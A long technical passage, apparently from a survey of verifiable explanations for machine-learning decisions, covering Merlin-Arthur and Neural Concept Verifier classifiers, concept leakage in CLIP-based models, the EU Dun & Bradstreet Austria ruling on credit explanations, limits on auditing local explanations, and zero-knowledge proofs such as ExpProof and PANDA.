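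Although κ is hard to compute, it cannot exceed the largest number of features in any one input. If Merlin may send only one column of a table with 14 columns, κ is at most 14. With both errors at 0.01, this guarantees a precision of about 0.87 for equal classes and α = 1. A similar guarantee is much harder to get for images. A 784-pixel image contains up to 784 square patches of a given size. With κ = 784 and a completeness error of 0.01, guaranteeing a precision of 0.8 requires that Morgana succeed on no more than about 3 images in 10,000. If Merlin may select any set of pixels, the limit on κ becomes 2^784, which is too large to give a useful guarantee.

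Some datasets have a very large κ. In an example from Wäldchen and colleagues, one class contains every image with exactly half its pixels red, and the other contains a single image that is entirely red. Each feature is a pattern of red pixels that covers half the image. The entirely red image contains all these patterns, while each image in the other class contains only one. For images of just 20 pixels, κ is 184,756.

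Wäldchen and colleagues give two reasons why κ is unlikely to cause much trouble in practice. First, Merlin and Arthur learn their strategy on training data but must apply it to new data, so an intricate set of pixels that exploits quirks of the training images is unlikely to keep working. Second, they conjecture that it would be computationally hard for Merlin to find a set of features with a high κ, even if one exists.

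*Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) proves a version of this conjecture in which Merlin and Arthur conspire to use features that are as uninformative as possible while keeping both error rates below given limits. The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of choosing *k* points in a network with as many connections between them as possible. Each point becomes an input from the wrong class, and each connection becomes a pair of inputs from the right class, for which Merlin can send either an informative or an uninformative feature. The uninformative feature also appears in the two wrong-class inputs at the ends of the connection. The soundness limit lets Morgana mislead Arthur on at most *k* of the wrong-class inputs, so Merlin has to solve the original network problem to use as many uninformative features as possible.

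Even coming close to the most deceptive strategy is hard, under a further unproved conjecture about finding dense parts of networks. If there are *m* possible features, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a factor of about *m*^(1/8) of it. But this factor is only between 5 and 6 for a million features, whereas Wäldchen notes that the most deceptive strategy can be worse than the error rates suggest by a factor of order *m*. He also points out that the result concerns the worst case. Classification is also NP-hard in the worst case, and neural networks still learn to do it. A dishonest supplier also needs to deceive people about only one dataset, whose structure may make the search easy.

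### When Merlin's search is easier than Morgana's

Wäldchen and colleagues argue that α should be reasonably large if Morgana's algorithm is at least as powerful as Merlin's. A supplier can give both players the same kind of network, or give Morgana more time. This is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee a large α, because the search can be easy on one class and hard on the other, even for the same algorithm.

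In an extreme case constructed for illustration, images in class A have exactly *k* nonzero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed number *s*. For each of these images, class B has one that contains the same *k* pixels and many other nonzero pixels. Merlin sends all *k* nonzero pixels for class A, and any *k* + 1 nonzero pixels for class B. Arthur answers "A" if he receives *k* pixels that add up to *s*, "B" if he receives *k* + 1 nonzero pixels, and "don't know" otherwise.

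Arthur is always right with Merlin's help, yet the features for class A are equally common in both classes, so their precision is 1/2. Merlin's task is easy because a class A image contains only the pixels he needs to send. To exploit the low precision, Morgana has to find *k* pixels in a class B image that add up to *s*, which is a version of the NP-hard subset sum problem. A practical Morgana would therefore usually fail on large images, and the soundness error would appear very low even though α was close to zero.

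Wäldchen and colleagues expect the rest of the image to have only a weak effect on the search in most real data. α can also be low simply because Morgana searches too little. Suppose an image contains 10,000 possible features, only one of which would mislead Arthur. A Morgana that tries 100 of them at random finds it about 1% of the time.

### More than two classes

The theorem covers only two classes and assumes that each input has exactly one correct label. Real data can violate the second assumption. In a census dataset that Wäldchen and colleagues used, about 0.6% of the records match another record in everything except income. The problem would probably be worse for lending, since two applicants with identical records may not both repay their loans.

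With more than two classes, Turan and colleagues apply the theorem to one class at a time, treating all the others as a single class. They note that this gives no direct guarantee about the final choice among all the classes. The guarantee is also weak for rare classes. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common classes, both errors are 0.01, and κ = α = 1. The theorem then guarantees an average precision of about 0.98 for each class against the rest. A feature that reveals nothing would have an average precision of 0.998, because two random inputs fall on the same side of such a division 99.8% of the time. The information bound is negative, because knowing whether an input belongs to one particular class out of 1,000 provides only about 0.01 bits.

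### Differences from an interactive proof

In the interactive proofs discussed earlier, soundness holds against every prover. Here, the soundness error is measured against one Morgana, and a better one might mislead Arthur more often. A recipient who distrusts the supplier's Morgana can train another, but a failed attack is only evidence that Arthur is sound, not proof. The theorem allows for this weakness through the parameter α, but nobody proves its value.

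More rounds reduce the risk of error in an interactive proof, but they would not do so here, because Arthur asks no random questions and always gives the same answer to the same feature.

The two error rates are also averages, so they don't limit the chance of error for an individual applicant. The theorem's conclusion is an average too, and Wäldchen and colleagues use Markov's inequality to convert it into a statement about individual features. If the average precision is 0.8, at least half of all inputs receive a feature with a precision of 0.6 or more, and the inequality gives no minimum for the others. An average of 0.99 is much more useful, because at least 90% of inputs then receive a feature with a precision of 0.9 or more. But an applicant can't tell from the theorem whether their own feature is one of them.

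## Neural Concept Verifier: the game played over concepts instead of pixels

When Turan and colleagues trained a Merlin-Arthur classifier on the pixels of ordinary photographs, Arthur rarely recognized what the photographs showed. The table gives completeness and soundness as shares of images instead of error rates, so higher is better.

| Images | Pixels Arthur sees | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
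| CLEVR-Hans3 (computer-generated scenes, 3 classes) | 1,500 of 16,384 | 96.59% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 32 of 1,024 | 15.27% | 96.31% |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 1,000 of 50,176 | 35.06% | 99.65% |

The high soundness on photographs means little, because Arthur's answer counts as sound when he says "don't know". On CIFAR-100, he names the right class only 15% of the time with Merlin's help, and presumably no more often when Morgana selects the pixels. If so, at least 81 of the 96 percentage points of soundness come from abstaining.

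Merlin could send only 3% of the pixels in a CIFAR-100 image, and one pixel carries only a color. Turan and colleagues also found pixel selections hard to optimize. Training took 1.3 days for CIFAR-100 and three days for ImageNet on a single GPU. Even on the simple scenes, where the method works, the selected pixels often cover whole objects or irrelevant background, so a recipient can't tell whether an object's color, shape or size mattered.

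### Replacing pixels with concepts

The Neural Concept Verifier (NCV) has the same three players, but they exchange concepts. A concept extractor first turns the image into a list of numbers, and Merlin and Morgana select entries from this list. The extractor is a pretrained network that stays frozen during the game.

For photographs, the extractor uses CLIP, a model that measures how well text fits an image. The concepts are the 10,000 most frequent one- and two-word phrases in a large collection of image captions. The extractor scores each image on every phrase, and each prover forwards 32 of those scores. For the computer-generated scenes, a different extractor separates the objects and describes them in 64 entries, and each prover forwards 12 of them.

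In each training round, the provers first adjust continuous weights on the concepts while Arthur stays fixed. The program then keeps the 12 or 32 concepts with the largest weights, sets the others to zero, and trains Arthur on the result. When Turan and colleagues left out Morgana and trained Arthur only on Merlin's selections, completeness stayed high but soundness fell to 37.9% on CIFAR-100 and 10.4% on ImageNet.

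Like most concept bottleneck models, NCV scores an image on named concepts, but its classifier, Arthur, is a neural network instead of the usual weighted sum of the scores. People can read the weights in a sum, but a weighted sum can't express a rule such as "exactly one blue shape", because a second blue shape would have to undo the effect of the first. In a toy test of this rule with perfect concepts, a linear classifier reached 67.7% accuracy and a small neural network reached 98.2%. Arthur's reasoning is harder to follow than a weighted sum, but the recipient knows that Arthur used only the selected concepts.

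### Where the accuracy comes from

The table compares NCV with an ordinary image classifier (a ResNet) and two concept bottleneck models. COCOLogic consists of photographs sorted into classes by logical rules about their contents.

| Dataset | ResNet | Linear concept model | Nonlinear concept model | NCV completeness | NCV soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.45% | 75.42% | 79.29% | 83.32% | 99.99% |
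| ImageNet | 76.01% | 68.59% | 69.02% | 67.04% | 99.94% |
| COCOLogic | 65.80% | 58.84% | 70.09% | 75.42% | 97.87% |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 97.87% | 95.44% | 98.13% | 98.92% | 100.00% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 98.71% | 89.12% | 97.83% | 97.89% | 100.00% |

NCV does best on CIFAR-100 and COCOLogic, but on ImageNet it falls below even the linear concept model.

NCV's lead on CIFAR-100 comes from the CLIP scores, not the game. Before adding the provers, Turan and colleagues trained Arthur on all 10,000 scores, and he reached 85.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 77.07% on ImageNet. Limiting him to Merlin's 32 concepts lowered accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-100 and 10 on ImageNet. The concept models in the table started from a sparser version of the CLIP scores, which put them at a disadvantage. Shorter explanations reduced accuracy further. With only four concepts, NCV's completeness was 69.32% on CIFAR-100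 and 55.96% on ImageNet.

Turan and colleagues attribute part of NCV's advantage over the pixel version to having fewer features to choose from. That can't be the reason on CIFAR-100, where NCV chooses from 10,000 concepts and the pixel version chooses from 1,024 pixels. A more likely reason is that each CLIP score summarizes the whole image. Training was also much faster, taking about 20 minutes for CIFAR-100 and five hours for ImageNet.

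The soundness scores are only as reliable as the Morgana used to measure them, and Merlin's failures provide a simple test of her. With Merlin's selections, Arthur fails on 16.68% of CIFAR-100 images, either by naming a wrong class or by abstaining. Whenever he names a wrong class, Morgana could have misled him by sending the same selection, so the best possible Morgana succeeds at least as often as Merlin's selections lead to wrong answers. The trained Morgana succeeded on only 0.01% of images. If Merlin's selections lead to wrong answers on more than 0.01%, she is missing selections that would mislead Arthur. The completeness score doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions, but anyone with access to the model can count the wrong answers.

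### Shortcuts in the training data

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the class in the training data but not elsewhere. In one version of the CLEVR-Hans data, for example, gray cubes go with one class in the training images but not in the test images. Turan and colleagues replaced part of the training data with clean images, which lack such links, and measured accuracy on clean test images.

| Clean share of training data | CLEVR-Hans3: nonlinear concept model | CLEVR-Hans3: NCV | CLEVR-Hans7: nonlinear concept model | CLEVR-Hans7: NCV |
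|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.04% | 94.21% | 90.69% | 92.23% |
| 1% | 94.84% | 97.11% | 92.65% | 94.68% |
| 5% | 96.13% | 98.88% | 95.19% | 96.24% |
| 20% | 98.09% | 98.82% | 97.00% | 97.74% |

In Turan and colleagues' figures, NCV had the highest test accuracy in every setting but one, although they write that it was highest in all of them. With no clean data, the nonlinear concept model did slightly better on CLEVR-Hans3, though by less than the variation between training runs. NCV did better on that dataset once 1% of the data, or 105 images, was clean.

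The rules of the game probably explain this. If gray cubes occur in only one class of the training data, Morgana can't find one in an image from another class, so Arthur loses nothing by relying on them. If the training data includes a few clean images with gray cubes in other classes, Morgana can send those cubes as false evidence, and Arthur has to learn a more reliable feature. A lender whose past records all contained the same bias would have no clean examples to correct it this way.

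### Why the guarantee remains a motivation

The precision bound from the previous section applies to NCV one class at a time, against all the others. Measuring the precision itself would require the same features to recur in different images.

With CLIP scores, two images practically never share a feature. A feature consists of 32 concepts and their exact scores, and another image contains it only if all 32 scores are identical. In a dataset, the only match would normally be the image that Merlin started from. The measured precision would then be 100% whichever concepts he chose, just as an exact income picked out a single applicant in the section on probabilistic explanations. Rounding the scores wouldn't help. Even if each score could only be high or low, with equal and independent chances, two images would agree on 32 given concepts about once in four billion comparisons, and ImageNet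 has only 1.2 million images.

Turan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They say the bound is easiest to evaluate for discrete encodings with a moderate number of concepts, and they don't estimate precision for any of their datasets. They use the theory to justify measuring completeness and soundness.

On the photographs, the bound would be useless even if κ and α had ideal values, because it can never exceed the completeness for the class. Completeness for an average ImageNet class is about 0.67, far below the 0.998 that an uninformative feature reaches with 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-100, the two figures are 0.83 and 0.98.

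The bound could be more informative for CLEVR-Hans3. If its three classes are equally common, an uninformative feature has an average precision of 0.56, while NCV's completeness would allow a guarantee of up to 0.99. The obstacle is κ, which Turan and colleagues suggest is at most the number of concepts active in an input. However, the original limit is the number of possible features in an input, and a feature here is a whole selection of 12 entries from 64. There are about 3.3 trillion such selections.

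The true κ may be far smaller, but even a moderate value can make the guarantee very weak. A run of 1,000 test images with no soundness errors is still compatible, at 99% confidence, with a true error rate of 0.46%. With that error rate and a κ of 200, the guaranteed precision would be about 0.35, below the 0.56 of an uninformative feature.

### Whether a concept's name matches what it responds to

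Merlin, Morgana and Arthur receive the concepts' scores but not their names. Swapping the names "fedora" and "tissue" would make the explanations wrong without changing completeness or soundness. These two measures therefore can't show whether a concept's name describes what the extractor responds to.

CLIP's scores often reflect the kind of object in the image more than the named part. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) compared images of the same class with and without a visible part, such as an animal's tail. On ImageNet, the average score for the part was 19.35 when it was visible and 19.18 when it wasn't. For images of another class that lacks the part, the average was 14.82. In 40% of the comparisons within a class, the images without the part scored higher. For bird photographs, the figure was 50%, the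 rate expected by chance.

Such a score is good evidence of the class even though it is poor evidence of a tail. Merlin therefore has a reason to send it, and Morgana has little chance of exploiting it. The recipient reads "tail" and looks for one in the picture, although the score may have come from the animal's head or the background.

Leakage occurs when concept scores carry information about the class that the named concepts don't contain. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trained linear concept models on 100 ImageNet classes, using random strings of letters or terms from Roman law as concepts, and accuracy still exceeded 85%. These models compute the scores with one linear step and the class with another, so together the steps form a linear classifier on the image encoding, whatever the concepts are called. When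 Tapli and colleagues added a nonlinear step before the scores, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

NCV's CLIP scores are also a linear function of an image encoding, once CLIP has scaled that encoding to a fixed length. Arthur is nonlinear but can still use leaked information. The limit of 32 concepts may reduce leakage. *VLG-CBM* (2024) notes that random concepts can approach the accuracy of carefully chosen ones as their number grows, and proposes controlling leakage by limiting how many concepts a model effectively uses. Rerunning NCV with random strings as concepts would show whether 32 is few enough. Using exact scores makes leakage easier. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) finds that another CLIP-based model leaks strongly because its classifier extracts class information from continuous scores.

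Turan and colleagues list the quality of the extractor among NCV's limitations. They cite *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025), which compares concept labels from foundation models such as CLIP with human or exact labels. On simple computer-generated images, CLIP's labels for colors and shapes agreed poorly with the true ones, but a model trained on CLIP's scores still detected the target object almost perfectly.

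Human labels don't remove the problem. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) gave classifiers the human annotations for each bird photograph. The best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time, while widely used concept models exceed 70% on the same dataset. Noise in the annotations explains part of the gap, but much of the models' extra information came from outside the bird parts named by the concepts. When the researchers computed each concept score from a small patch of the image, the accuracy recoverable from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, scores for the body, wings and tail often responded to the bird's head.

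Some of NCV's explanations are also circular. For ImageNet's "candle" class, the concepts Merlin selected most often were "candle", "candles", "advent", "yen" and "cover". The first two show that CLIP recognized a candle, but not how. The list for "cowboy hat" was more informative: "fedora", "cowgirl", "rodeo", "southwestern" and "boots".

### What a proof about concepts says about the image

Even if the concepts did mean what their names suggest, a high score for one concept might not be enough for the decision. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that distinguishes two kinds of penguin. The model classifies one bird as a royal penguin, and the explanation is that it detected a royal penguin's beak, with a score of 8. Another image could have the same score for the royal penguin's beak and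 still be classified as an emperor penguin, because its scores for the emperor's beak and neck patch are higher. Soria and colleagues therefore compute conditions on the internal scores that guarantee the class for every image that meets them.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines sufficiency over concepts differently. A set of concepts in one image's encoding is sufficient if the model keeps its original answer when the other concepts are erased in every combination. With *n* other concepts, this takes 2^*n* checks. If restoring a concept can never turn the model away from its original answer, one check with all the other concepts erased is enough. The result covers only altered versions of that one encoding, not other images with the same concepts.

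Arthur receives only the selected scores, so NCV needs neither calculation to show that they determine his answer. But this applies only to the last stage of the system. Morgana can hide scores but can't change them, so soundness doesn't cover an attacker who alters the image or the scores. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) finds that concept bottlenecks make models more robust to geometric changes to the image, but more vulnerable to attacks on the concepts.

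A recipient who wants to know which part of the photograph was responsible has to ask which pixels guarantee the selected scores. This is the original sufficiency question, but the network to check is now the extractor, which for photographs is far larger than Arthur.

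## What outsiders can check when the model is confidential

Most of the checks described so far require the recipient to run the model on inputs they choose, and solver certificates also require the weights. A bank that treats its model as a trade secret will refuse to share the weights and may not allow unlimited queries. The applicant then has only the decision, the explanation and whatever the law provides.

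### What a person refused credit may demand

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, ruled on the right to an explanation of an automated decision. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had found her insufficiently creditworthy.

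The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The agency told the customer that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed the rest was a trade secret. In 2019 an Austrian court found this explanation inadequate. When the customer tried to enforce that ruling, a court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula and the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that the customer could verify the information.

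The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice for guidance. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that people can understand which of their data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over an algorithm is not enough. The Court suggests telling people to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a contrastive explanation, but a customer who cannot run the model cannot confirm it.

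A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had normally denied access that would reveal a trade secret, and the Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow this. Supervisory authorities can demand all the information they need for their tasks, and their staff have a duty of professional secrecy. An authority could therefore obtain the weights and run a solver. However, the Court describes the task of the authority or court as weighing the competing interests, which doesn't require testing whether the explanation is true.

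### Comparing explanations with other people's decisions

With the expert's list of scores, the customer could have compared what the agency told her with how it treated other people. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how much an outsider can learn from such comparisons. The auditor could be a regulator or a group of customers who pool their records. The auditor receives a random sample of inputs, with the model's output and the explanation for each, but cannot choose the inputs.

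An explanation here consists of a region around the input and a simple rule that should match the model's output within that region. For a list of features, the region contains every input that shares the listed values, and the rule predicts the same class for all of them. LIME and gradient methods imply a linear rule in a small region around the input. Shapley values don't fit this definition because they don't specify a region or a rule.

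The local loss of an explanation is the share of real inputs in its region for which the rule gives the wrong output. For a list of features, this is one minus the precision with respect to the model's output. In the lender's 100 records from the section on probabilistic explanations, {1} had a precision of 40% for the accepted applicant, so its local loss is 60%.

An explanation counts as misleading if its local loss reaches a threshold γ that the auditor chooses. The auditor must estimate the share of inputs that receive misleading explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg regard a low share as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a provider, since an explanation can match the model locally and still mislead in other ways.

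The auditor can learn about a region only from sampled inputs that fall inside it. Let λ be the probability that a random input falls in the smallest region the provider uses. Suppose the auditor wants to estimate the share of misleading explanations to within ε, with the same relative leeway in the threshold γ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for every auditor there are a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time, if the number of decisions in the sample is at most

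1 / (2592 · λ^(1 − 8ε)).

The theorem assumes that ε is below 1/48, that γ is below 1/3, and that the data meet mild conditions. For small ε, the number of decisions needed grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. This rate is roughly right, because a method that splits the sample in two and tests the explanations in one half against the decisions in the other needs a sample that also grows in proportion to 1/λ.

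The proof constructs models for which about half of the explanations are misleading, and others for which the share is higher by 4ε. An auditor who sees fewer than about 1/ε inputs in each region gets no information about which kind of model produced them. With ε = 0.01, the auditor can't distinguish 50% from 54%. The theorem doesn't imply that the auditor would also fail to distinguish 50% from zero.

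Finding a single contradiction takes fewer decisions than making an accurate estimate, because any applicant can fall into any other applicant's region. If each region contains one input in a million, 1,000 pooled decisions produce one overlap on average. The number of decisions needed for one overlap grows with the square root of 1/λ, where λ is the share of inputs in a region. An overlap disproves a claim of strict sufficiency if the two applicants received different decisions. But a bank that keeps its own records can make sure that no past decision contradicts an explanation before sending it, so only later applicants could show that the explanation is false.

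### Why high-dimensional explanations escape the audit

Regions can become extremely small when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example where the data lie on three concentric spheres, with one class on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer ones. A linear rule works only in regions where the spheres are almost flat. For a point on the outer sphere, any ball-shaped region either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or contains at most a fraction 3^(1−*d*) of the data, where *d* is the number of features.

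The table uses this fraction as λ and sets ε to 0.01. The third column gives the sample size up to which the theorem shows that the auditor can fail.

| Features | Region contains at most | Accurate estimate can fail with up to | Decisions for one expected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 input in 1.2 billion | 84,000 decisions | 34,000 |
| 30 | 1 input in 69 trillion | 2.1 billion decisions | 8.3 million |
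| 50 | 1 input in 2.4 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^18 decisions | 490 billion |

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say that one can construct high-dimensional examples similar to the theorem's hard cases for box-shaped regions. Real data may be much easier to audit than these constructed examples. They expect Anchor's explanations to be auditable for tables with few features, because Anchor looks for rules that cover many inputs. For images, they expect the regions to be tiny, because an explanation tied to the pixels of one photograph applies to almost no other natural photograph.

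An auditor who can choose the inputs avoids this problem, because the earlier sampling test for precision needs about 1,060 queries regardless of the number of features. An auditor with the same access to a Merlin-Arthur classifier could test it with their own Morgana.

The bank could, however, answer these queries with a different model from the one it uses for customers. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes earlier research on companies that present a compliant model during an audit and deploy another afterwards. It also cites a proof that no way of choosing queries is better than uniform random sampling when the possible models are varied enough. Choosing queries more carefully therefore doesn't solve the problem in general, and the auditor needs some way to ensure that the bank uses the same model for the audit and for customers.

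### Committing to a model and proving the procedure

To make a cryptographic commitment to its model, the bank publishes a short string computed from the weights before it receives any applications. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the bank cannot later pass off different weights as the original ones. The commitment has to be public, because a bank that gave each applicant a separate one could use a different model for each.

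A zero-knowledge proof then convinces the recipient that a statement about the hidden weights is true without revealing anything else about them. The colour-blind verifier in the first section similarly learns that two balls differ in colour, but not what the colours are. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) introduces the idea with the example of software that decides whether a citizen qualifies for a benefit. The citizen can prove that the program was run correctly on their income without revealing it.

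Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, combine the two tools to prove that a bank computed a LIME explanation correctly. LIME samples points around the applicant's data, runs the model on them and fits a linear model to the outputs, usually giving nearby points more weight. It then reports the features with the largest coefficients. The bank could manipulate any of these steps, so the proof covers each of them:

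- **Sampling.** The bank commits to a random number in advance, and the applicant sends another with the query. A hash function generates the points from the sum of the two numbers, so neither party can choose them.
- **Weighting.** The proof looks up each weight in a fixed table, because exponentials are awkward to compute inside a zero-knowledge proof.
- **Model outputs.** The bank proves that the committed model gives the stated output for every sampled point.
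- **Fitting.** The bank solves the fitting problem outside the proof, then supplies a second set of numbers that limits how much better any other solution could be. Checking this limit is easier than solving the problem again.

The numbers in the last step play the same role as the multipliers that certify a solver's result.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three credit and income datasets with 14 to 23 features. The neural networks had two layers of 16 hidden units, or roughly 500 to 700 weights. Each explanation used 300 sampled points. They also tested BorderLIME, which first searches for the nearest point with a different output and explains the model there.

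| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce a proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

The bank therefore does nearly all the computation, and the applicant could check the proof on a phone. However, the system makes the network's architecture public. The bank also has to round the network's weights to four decimal places, which reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

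A contrastive explanation should take much less computation to prove. The bank would have to prove only two runs of the committed model instead of 300, one on the applicant's data and one on the altered data. Yadav and colleagues don't test this, but their system already contains a component that proves a run. The customer in the Austrian case could then confirm, without seeing the formula, that different data would have changed the result.

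### Correct explanations that reveal little

ExpProof proves that the bank used one model throughout and followed the stated procedure, but not that the reported features are sufficient. For the lender's applicant (1,1,1,0), a correct run of LIME that reports one feature would normally choose feature 1, which has the largest effect. The proof would pass, but feature 1 is not sufficient, because the model refuses (1,0,0,0).

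Yadav and colleagues also point out that a bank can train a model to produce harmless-looking explanations for biased decisions. The bank can then commit to that model and give a valid proof for every explanation. Preventing this would require another proof about how the bank trained the model.

Even an honest bank's explanation may not help the recipient predict anything else the model does. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the models the recipient considers possible and keep only those that fit both the prediction and the explanation. They call the explanation informative if, for some random samples of inputs, the remaining models allow fewer combinations of outputs than the models that fit the prediction alone.

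SHAP scores and Anchor's rules are provably uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Suppose a rule has a precision of 95%. A deep enough tree can isolate each input in a finite sample in its own tiny region, so it can give any outputs on the sample and still have a precision of exactly 95%. The recipient therefore can't rule out any combination of outputs on the sample. This argument fails for a strictly sufficient set, which fixes the output everywhere in its region.

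The same explanations become informative when the recipient knows that the tree is shallow, and gradients become informative when the recipient knows that the model's gradients and curvature are small. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest providing information about the model's stability along with explanations. A bank with a confidential model would also have to prove that this information is correct.

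### Proofs about larger hidden models

In principle, a bank could also prove sufficiency without revealing its weights. Yadav and colleagues cite a classic result that every claim in NP has a zero-knowledge proof. If a solver has found a certificate of reasonable length, the bank can use such a proof to show that it has one the checker would accept. The computation required depends on the certificate's length, and solver proofs can be long even for small networks.

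PANDA, the robustness system from the section on interactive proofs, avoids long certificates by using linear bounds. Its proofs must also avoid revealing the weights indirectly. For some activation functions, for example, the natural check has several cases, and stating which one applies would reveal information about the hidden bounds. Zhong and colleagues replace this check with one that has the same form in every case.

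Confidentiality requires a lot of extra computation. For the digit network mentioned earlier, producing the proof took about 500 times as long as calculating the bounds alone, and created a 17 MB file. The tested version doesn't yet hide the weights, because it uses simpler variants of the protocols that lack the zero-knowledge property. Zhong and colleagues expect the full variants to increase the proving time by only a small constant factor, but warn against using the current program with confidential models.

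PANDA is still a large advance on FairProof, an earlier system that can prove local fairness and robustness. FairProof lists every combination of active and inactive hidden units, so its running time grows exponentially, and Zhong and colleagues report that it can handle only about 100 parameters. Another recent system, Azkaban, is slower than PANDA and produces larger proofs, but it guarantees that rounding cannot make a false claim pass. SecureCROWN also hides the applicant's data from the bank, but it doesn't protect against a bank that breaks the protocol.

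Proofs about a whole model can cover even larger networks. *FairZK* (2025) calculates a fairness measure from the weights and summary information about the inputs, so it doesn't need to prove the model's output for every input in a dataset.

| System | What the proof covers | Parameters | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpProof | One LIME explanation | up to about 700 | 1.2 minutes |
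| PANDA | Robustness around one input | 2.9 million | 3.8 minutes |
| *FairZK* | Fairness of the whole model | 47 million | 5.7 minutes |

The systems ran on different computers and proved different claims, so these times don't show which is most efficient. A fairness proof for the whole model also doesn't explain why an individual applicant was refused.

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) uses an interactive proof for a different kind of explanation, which predicts how a model's output would change if its training data were different. The verifier has to retrain the model several times, but the number of times depends on the required accuracy, not on the size of the dataset. This helps a recipient who distrusts the prover's calculations, but retraining requires the training data, which a bank would rarely share with an applicant.

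A supervisory authority that has obtained the weights doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof, because it can run a solver or test the model itself. It would still benefit from a public commitment, because without one it can't be sure that it received the weights of the model that refused the customer.
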